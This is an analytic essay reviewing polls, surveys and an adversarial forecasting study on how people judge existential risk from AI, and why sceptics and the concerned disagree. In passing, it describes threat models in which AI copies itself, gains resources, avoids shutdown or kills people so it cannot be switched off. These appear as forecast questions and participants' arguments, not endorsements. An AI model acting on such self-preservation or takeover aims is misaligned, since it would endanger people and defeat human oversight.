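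The utopia version changed the facts as well as drawing attention to them. In the sample of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). Two people can therefore disagree about how bad extinction is because they make different forecasts. When everyone has to assume the same wonderful future, any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about values.

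We can use this to compare the public with people who have made existential risk their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited a group of them through social media groups dedicated to reducing existential risk and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of this group, 85.7% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, and 94.6% did in the utopia version. The gap between them and the British public was:

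no prompt: 85.7 − 23.5 = 62.2 percentage points

utopia: 94.6 − 76.7 = 17.9 percentage points

About 70% of the gap disappeared when both groups assumed the same future. For the American public, the figure was about 60%. The remaining 18 to 28 points are a rough estimate of how far the two groups differ in values. But these figures include only 65 of the committed people, and because nearly all of them found extinction uniquely bad from the start, the gap was almost bound to shrink.

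### What would people give up for safety?

Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual risk was 5%. Among 143 Chinese respondents, the medians were 40% and 15%.

Taken literally, the American answer implies a strange set of values. Suppose that people multiply the probability of a problem by how bad it would be, and think society could do equally much about every problem. A 30% risk of extinction would then be as important as today's leading problem:

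0.3 × badness of extinction = badness of the leading problem

badness of extinction ≈ 3.3 × badness of the leading problem

Hardly anyone can believe that the death of every human being would be only about three times as bad as the state of American healthcare. People probably chose 30% because it sounded high enough, and the answer was easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them to set a threshold for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. That half then set a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% for the other half.

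But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and current problems such as healthcare and education, people with the lower threshold gave almost the same answers as the rest. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on weighing probabilities against stakes didn't change priorities either. It lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, which may have given people a reason to worry less.

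In another sample, Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. These questions covered extinction from any cause, but the ranking resembles the low priority that people who believed in extinction from AI gave to AI in The Argument's poll.

A priority that stays the same when people change their minds about the facts looks like a value. People may think that those suffering now have a stronger claim to help than those who might suffer later, a possibility that Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine rigorously. People may also have doubts about what would work. In the sample of 185 Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they could still expect a government to waste the money.

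Polls about AI cover more concrete trade-offs. In the September 2026 poll for Politico, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, according to The Express Tribune. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. They may be like Carla, who accepts a serious risk of catastrophe for the sake of the benefits, or they may think the risk is smaller. In the whole sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so the other 37%, who saw less risk or gave no view, could include everyone who wanted development to continue.

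The totals do show that some people saw a danger and didn't ask for a pause:

63% − 48% = at least 15% of adults

That is about a quarter of everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. But 21% of adults chose neither option, so all of these people could have been undecided. A breakdown of the answers by perceived risk would show how many Americans agree with Carla.

Competition with China creates another trade-off. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and most wanted stricter rules for AI even if the US might lose its lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

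Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet large majorities of every political group also wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. When pollsters make people choose between leading in AI and safety, most choose safety.

Voters who choose speed may care about safety as much as those who choose strict rules. They might expect China to be more reckless and so see an American lead as the safer option. Similarly, some who choose strict rules may not believe that rules would make the US lose its lead. To find out what people value, pollsters would have to state the probabilities. They could ask, for example, whether someone would accept a 10% higher chance of China taking the lead in return for a 1% lower chance of catastrophe.

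In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the same voters to choose between no regulation and each of two alternatives. 8% chose no regulation over mandatory safety standards, and 17% chose it over a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. So some voters who would accept safety standards would prefer no rules to a temporary ban, though the survey used opt-in panels, which makes such small percentages unreliable. These voters might think a ban would give up too much, or they might think the danger is too small to justify one.

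### Could the end of humanity be acceptable?

Some people say they wouldn't mind human extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' two American samples, about 7% said it would be good if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years, and another 25% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. In China, 9% said it would be good and 21% said neither.

About a third of these Americans therefore did not call extinction bad. That is more than the quarter of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned about AI threatening human survival, so indifference to extinction could in principle explain why all of them were unconcerned.

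Many of the indifferent answers were not firm, so they probably don't show a real disagreement about values. In the sample of 251 Americans, 66.1% called extinction bad. Coleman and colleagues then immediately asked the same people to rate how bad it would be from 1 to 7, and 73.7% gave a rating above the midpoint (5 or more). So at least 7.6% of the sample, more than a fifth of those who had said "good" or "neither", gave extinction a rating that high after declining to call it bad. For them, "neither good nor bad" may have meant that they had never thought about it. The answers of people who called extinction good are harder to explain this way, but there are few such people, and the samples were small.

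The question also didn't specify what would come after humanity. Someone might dread an empty planet but accept one where AI systems continued science and art. That future would address one of the most common objections to extinction, the loss of all human progress, but people would still have died. Answers about extinction in general are therefore a poor guide to what people think of AI replacing humanity.

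In late 2025, Rasmussen and an advocacy website, StoppingSocialism.com, surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40. Rasmussen Reports published the main result under the headline *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Giving AI some power is milder than letting it replace humanity, since people who delegate a decision usually expect to be able to take it back. But existential risk includes a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and some of these voters might not think losing control would be very bad.

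Many more people expect the world to end for reasons unrelated to AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes how Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the US and Canada, including a national sample of 1,409 Americans. They developed a measure of beliefs about the end of the world and tested it on Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. These beliefs helped predict how much risk people saw in five global threats, how much they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action to prevent it.

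Petrova (2026) writes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people's stories about the end of the world affect whether they want to prevent a crisis or ignore it. AI was one of the threats considered. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that "there'll be a utopia afterwards".

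Belief in an afterlife may have a similar effect. Levesque (2016), writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes five studies that compared belief in a literal immortal soul with belief in symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's children or work. The end of the world would put an end to symbolic immortality, but an immortal soul would survive it.

A religious person who calmly awaits the end of the world may be calm because of a belief about facts rather than a difference in values. If they expect paradise afterwards, they don't think the end of the world would be the end of everything good. They could agree with a worried atheist that the permanent loss of all human life and happiness would be terrible, but deny that it will happen. The British and American respondents in Schubert and colleagues' study also judged extinction by what would be lost. Any difference in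 values between the believer and the atheist would only appear if they agreed about the afterlife.

### Do political values divide people?

If political values explained who worries about AI, Democrats and Republicans should expect very different results from it. For Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers surveyed about 1,300 Americans from a randomly recruited panel in February and March 2026, and surveyed most of them again in June and July. The parties disagreed much more about some subjects than others:

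| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research (spring) | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI will be bad for the US over the next ten years (summer) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI will be bad for jobs (summer) | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will be bad for the environment (summer) | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (summer) | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The gap between the parties in overall pessimism is small. Age made a larger difference. 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the US, compared with 30% of people aged 65 or over. The gap by AI use was larger still, with 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expecting it to be bad, compared with 29% of heavy users. Party matters most on questions about the environment and regulation, which divided Americans long before AI did. People seem to apply their existing political views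 to AI when it raises issues they already argue about.

The gap on regulation may not be entirely about values, either. Someone who says the government has done too little is also judging the government, and in 2026 the president was a Republican. The AI Policy Institute avoided part of this problem by asking about requirements instead of the government's record. It found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with survey statements, so both figures may be too high, but that wouldn't explain why the parties are so close.

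The gap over the danger itself looks wider in newer data. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans covers only the strongest answer, and counting Republicans who call the risks "somewhat serious" would narrow it.

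In the Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters differed by 10 points on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity. Landymore reports that 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted to continue building powerful AI for its benefits. This 12-point gap is about what we would expect if both groups had the same values and slightly different beliefs about the risk, though it doesn't prove that they do.

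Political leaders may be shaping those beliefs. The Express Tribune notes that Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI as an economic priority. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust, which would help explain why liberals became much more worried between 2023 and 2026 while conservatives did not. If so, values affect whom people believe, and therefore what they think the facts are. Republicans could then become more worried quite quickly if their leaders did, without changing their values.

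### Values that make people worry

Values can also make people more worried about AI. A person may think it wrong to build a machine that replaces human judgement, or to create a mind at all, even if nobody gets hurt. She would be the opposite of Carla, since no proof of safety would persuade her to go ahead.

Polls seldom separate this kind of objection from an ordinary fear of harm. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. These answers are predictions, and a person can expect AI to have harmful unintended outcomes without thinking it was wrong to build it.

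Religious differences hint slightly at moral objections to AI. In 2023, Business Insider reported a poll in which 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI could be dangerous for society, compared with 24% of other Christians. Some of these evangelicals may have objected to people creating something in their own image. Others may have distrusted technology companies, which would be a belief about who is building AI rather than a moral objection to it. The poll also shows that religion doesn't lead everyone to accept the risk calmly, even though some believers look forward to the end of the world.

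In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, 21% of voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards. Some of them may have had moral objections to such AI. But the ban would end once research had proved the systems safe, so it addressed danger, not the belief that such systems are wrong in themselves. Voters with that belief would have had to choose the ban as the nearest option, and most polls would count them as concerned.

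## Do people change their minds after hearing the arguments at length?

Hearing the case for worrying about AI should make people less calm if they are calm only because they have never heard it, but it should have little effect on people who have already weighed it. In 2023, researchers tested this by recruiting people with sharply opposed views on AI and paying them to argue with each other for eight weeks.

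### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

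In this study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk, because AI could take permanent control of a large human population without meeting the definition.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on existential risk from AI. Most of them also questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for a question whose answer would change their minds. Between calls, participants debated on an online forum,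 where moderators stepped in if the discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

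The sceptics' estimates barely changed. Five people raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them, which accounted for nearly all of the narrowing between the groups. But little of this was due to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation or about how seriously people were taking the risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react.

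The sceptics' low estimates don't seem to come from a failure to understand the arguments. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each side's account of its opponents mostly matched what the opponents had written, with at least one exception. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

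Both these sceptics and the concerned group held considered judgements by the definition used so far, since they had learned the best opposing arguments and kept their views. At least one group must be badly wrong about the probability, so a considered judgement can still be mistaken.

The organisers had also chosen people who would be hard to persuade. The sceptics had already spent part of 2022 in a tournament where experts had an incentive to convince them, and the organisers only recruited those whose estimates were still below 1%. Anyone who could be persuaded by one good argument probably had been by then. Academics who join adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely switch sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated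 answer.

Another reader of the summary thought the result should trouble the concerned group. He wrote that if a long argument about the future can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. This is a reasonable point, but superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions about politics that resolved within two years. Nobody knows whether they can forecast AI to 2100. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

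### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, events that would show one side or both to have been wrong. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and gave participants about an hour for each of four more detailed questions. For every crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much closer the two sides' forecasts of catastrophe should move once each answer was known.

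The most useful question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median member of the concerned group 25%.

Two participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, show how the calculation works. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. If it didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would come down to 19.4%. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the gap they should expect to have afterwards is:

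0.22 × (30.5 − 0.22) + 0.78 × (19.4 − 0.2) ≈ 21.6 points

Answering the best question in the study would therefore close about one point of the gap, or roughly 5%. Yael and Blake would move closer only if the dangerous abilities failed to appear and Yael became less worried. If the abilities did appear, the two would disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate would rise much further than Blake's.

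Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Asking sceptics what they expect to change their minds will therefore always produce small numbers. It is more revealing to ask how much a surprise would move them. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities. This is a tenfold rise, but 1% is still far below the concerned group's estimate.

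Another question, whose answer would have pushed the sides further apart, was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said the outcome would make no difference to them. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. Each side expected to learn from people whose reasoning it already trusted, which may help explain why 80 hours of hearing from the other side had so little effect.

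Faster progress wouldn't settle the dispute either. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. But ten participants thought such growth would raise existential risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing so fast must be running on powerful AI, which is dangerous, while others reasoned that if people could get that much useful work out of AI, they must have learned to control it.

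### Timing, danger or values?

The two sides agreed about the arrival of what the study called powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100 and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the risk once it exists would be roughly:

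sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned group: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the risk would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Like Ben, they expect advanced AI but doubt that it will be dangerous.

Timing matters in a different way. Participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, made up of extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median estimates were:

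| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(Each row gives the median of a separate set of answers, so the first three rows don't add up to the last.)

The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 0.12%, and the chance of at least one outcome from a wider list within 1,000 years at 30%. Most of the difference comes from the wider list. They put the chance of something on that list happening before 2100 at 7.6%, which is already about 60 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. Extending the period to 1,000 years raises the 7.6% about fourfold.

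The groups disagree more about when AI will do serious harm than about whether it ever will. For the wider set of outcomes, the gap between them shrinks from 27.4 points before 2100 to 10 points over 1,000 years. For extinction and permanent collapse before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics', compared with less than five times for the wider set. This suggests that the groups also disagree about how bad the harm would get.

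The sceptics doubted AI's capability, but at a later stage than most polls ask about. They thought AI would take a long time to go from outperforming people at most mental work to running the world. Asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave one of 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, as driving has, and expected robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

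The groups disagreed most about what goals AI would have. The median probability they gave to extinction caused by people misusing AI before 2100 was 0.5% in the concerned group and 0.03% among sceptics. For AI causing extinction on purpose, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. The sceptics argued that an AI could have an enormous range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group replied that an AI could kill people without hating them, to take the land and energy they use or to make sure they couldn't switch it off.

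The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. The two groups therefore disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

Underneath these forecasts were different ideas about where to start. The sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose that each list has five items, each with an even chance of happening. The probability of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The sceptics' list then gives a 3% chance of extinction, while the concerned group's list gives a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is the same, and neither list is obviously the right one. (Carlsmith's six claims follow the sceptics' pattern, though he used them to argue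 that the risk is serious.)

The sceptics also put little weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, because such arguments about the future have often been wrong. The concerned group thought that past trends were a poor guide to something so new. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these as differences in worldview. They concern what counts as good evidence rather than what would be good or bad.

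The study found little sign of a disagreement about values, though it wasn't designed to look for one. Several sceptics objected to being treated as if they didn't care. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. These sceptics differ from the quarter of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned. The clearest hint of a value difference is that some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future.

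### AI researchers who have not met the arguments

Superforecasters who have spent 80 hours on the subject are unusual, even compared with people who work on AI. The concerned group's reply to Blake relies on the idea of instrumental convergence. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", experts who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think they could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", experts who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Experts with the tool view tended to want advanced AI sooner.

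The beliefs in each cluster tend to go together, but many experts hold some from each. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and that somebody should still work on it.

Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the area of safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. But only about 26 experts knew about scalable oversight, and perhaps ten of them were AI safety researchers, who mostly rejected the claim. If all ten rejected it, then about four of the other 16 accepted it, or 25%. In a group of 16, the difference between 25%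 and 41% could be chance.

Reading the arguments changed people's minds much less than already knowing them seemed to. Field's short passages had no clear effect, even though experts rated the one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as fairly convincing. Some readers dismissed what they read on principle. One objected to forecasts that extend a trend: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." Blake's side made a similar complaint about theory, so more reading of the same kind might not have changed their minds.

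*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a class on AI expected AI to overtake humans sooner and were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The class may have changed their minds, or students who already took AI seriously may have signed up for it.

### Why 3% doesn't mean that 97% dismiss the risk

A much larger survey seems to show that AI researchers are hardly worried about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers they surveyed in June and July 2024. Only 3.4% of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that long-term, speculative risks get too much attention and that researchers see AI as a normal technology.

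But the question let people name only their greatest worry, and their answers fell into about 50 categories. The most common, malicious use, made up 10.6% of answers. If naming a different worry meant dismissing existential risk, as the 97% figure assumes, then 89% of researchers would also dismiss the risk of criminals and armies using AI to do harm. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

The categories also split up answers that belong together. O’Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding them together gives:

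3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.0% = 10.4%

That would make them as common as concerns about malicious use. The true total may be a little lower, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories, and not everyone who worried about control had a catastrophe in mind.

Letting people choose more than one risk can also reveal concern that a single-answer question would miss. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked from 24 risks the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Of these experts, 21.6% included AI with dangerous capabilities, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks. Dangerous capabilities need not lead to extinction, however, and the question covered only five years.

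Surveys that ask researchers for a probability get a very different result. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as if they could see the future, and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The two results are still compatible, because a researcher might think there is a 5% chance of extinction and be more worried about fake news, which already exists. The 3% is more comparable to the 6% of American voters who ranked AI among their top two issues than to a count of people who believe in the danger.

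Half of the researchers in the survey thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Among those who did not think it inevitable, only 1% did, while 10% worried most about hype. Doubt about the technology seems to make some researchers less worried about existential risk, but very few put that risk first even among those who thought AGI was inevitable.

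### One evening, or three minutes

Ordinary people rarely spend 80 hours on a question like this, and the audience at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 spent about an hour. Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety organisation and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people used their phones to submit estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

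*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer among 89 people who took both surveys went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but it partly reflects the width of the ranges. The mean rose only from about 50% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to change their answer:

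| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what we would expect if unfamiliarity had been holding people's estimates down. But before the talk, the newcomers' estimates were no lower than the experts', and how much people had heard about the subject had no clear connection with how high they put the risk. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher estimates than the experts. They may have caught up on something important, or they may have heard a persuasive speaker for the first time and not yet thought of the objections.

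We also can't learn much about unconcerned people from the event, because hardly any attended. People who think the idea of extinction from AI is silly don't usually go to a talk about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so only about six people did not agree. That number fell to about four afterwards.

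Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the average change among those who stayed would be too high. Those who stayed may also have given higher numbers out of politeness. The survey's anonymity should have reduced this pressure, but everyone knew what Soares hoped to hear. He also co-wrote the report.

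People feel even more pressure to please when researchers ask them directly whether a text has changed their minds. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short readings on AI risk: a summary of experts' warnings, an explanation of how AI could pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old hiring adults to run a company, or a story in which people gradually lose control. They spent about three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 21% said they were much more concerned.

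Wilson concludes that public opinion is easy to influence. But he didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand, and the possible answers leaned heavily one way. People could say that they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone choosing at random would therefore report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned", so random answers would average:

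(−1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 5 = 1

The actual average was 1.5. People probably weren't answering at random, but random answers would also have looked like success on this scale, so the average can't show how much the readings achieved. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had an extra reason to be encouraging. The story scored highest, at 1.88, and the explanation of literal goals lowest, at 1.24, but with about 25 people per reading, the differences could easily be due to chance.

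Wilson believed, from talking to sceptics he knew, that they mostly didn't understand the risks. Many of Field's experts would fit that description, but the superforecasters would not. To find out which group the unconcerned public resembles, researchers would need to recruit people who have no interest in AI and would never buy a ticket.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to let people hear the arguments at length. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, often pay them to attend, and give them balanced briefings and experts from both sides to question over several days. For advanced AI, organisers could put the same questions to a second random sample that stayed at home. This would show how much of any change came from the news, which changed several people's views in the 2023 collaboration. Participants would also need to estimate separately when powerful AI will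 arrive and how dangerous it will be, then say how much risk they would accept for its benefits. Without those separate questions, organisers could not tell why participants who heard the arguments remained unconcerned.

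## What changes when messages vary the timeline or the danger described?

Most people hear about AI risk from headlines or politicians, and few will ever spend an evening on it. Framing experiments test whether such short messages affect how soon people expect advanced AI, how dangerous they think it is, or what they want done about it.

### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

If people are calm because they don't believe AI will become powerful, telling them that powerful AI is close should worry them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea on 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups each read a short text about "transformative AI" that would threaten people's jobs and arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no timeline.

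The texts differed only in the date. They said experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

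The texts barely changed the dates people expected. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), readers thought automation might come somewhat sooner, and the three groups of readers combined were modestly more worried about unemployment than the group given no timeline, but their policy preferences were essentially the same. Individually, only the 2060 text clearly raised worry about job loss, the opposite of what one would expect if nearer dangers were more frightening.

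It would be a mistake to conclude that distant dates frighten people more. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. Chance alone will often produce differences of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) between groups that small:

one group of readers against the group with no timeline: 1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

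all readers against the group with no timeline: 1.96 × √(1/1,830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

Suppose all three texts really raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation. The combined comparison would probably detect this, but each separate comparison would detect it only about half the time, so it would not be surprising if only one of the three showed a clear result. The safest conclusion is that reading about the threat worried people slightly and the date made no clear difference. Menon and Zhang tried to change beliefs about timing, but their texts may have raised worry mainly by reminding people of the danger.

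None of this shows that timelines are irrelevant to concern. A text about timing can only change worry through timing if it first changes when people expect AI to arrive:

change in worry = change in expected date × worry added by each year

Menon and Zhang, who describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", found that reading a few paragraphs changed people's expected date only slightly. We can therefore learn very little from the experiment about how much worry each year adds. Suppose that people's worry rises by one point on a 100-point scale for each year they bring the date forward. A text that brought it forward by six months would add half a point, which a survey of this size couldn't detect. A change of twenty years would add 20 points.

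Many participants may also have learned little from the texts, because Americans' timelines were already short. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 has no reason to move her estimate earlier after reading a text that predicts 2030, and a text that predicts 2060 might move it later. These shifts could partly cancel out in the averages.

The measure could also miss changes in people's timelines for the technology, because participants estimated when AI would take over jobs, not when it would be able to. A person could believe the text about 2026 completely and still expect hospitals to employ human nurses for decades, as most economists seem to.

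### Why a near date may not feel near

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people tend to picture distant events in vague, abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. A machine that takes your job in two years should therefore feel more real than one that takes it in 36.

But time is only one kind of distance in the theory. An event can also feel remote because it would happen in another place, or to people unlike oneself, or because it seems unlikely. A date of 2026 makes the danger closer in time, but if the date sounds absurd, the danger feels more hypothetical. The researchers similarly suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a nearer date could have worried the people who believed it without affecting the rest.

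Asking readers how believable they found the date would help to test this. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't examine the credibility of expert forecasts, and that a single survey can't track how people's views change. Repeating the experiment now would also help, because AI has become far more capable since March 2024 and a date two years away should sound less absurd.

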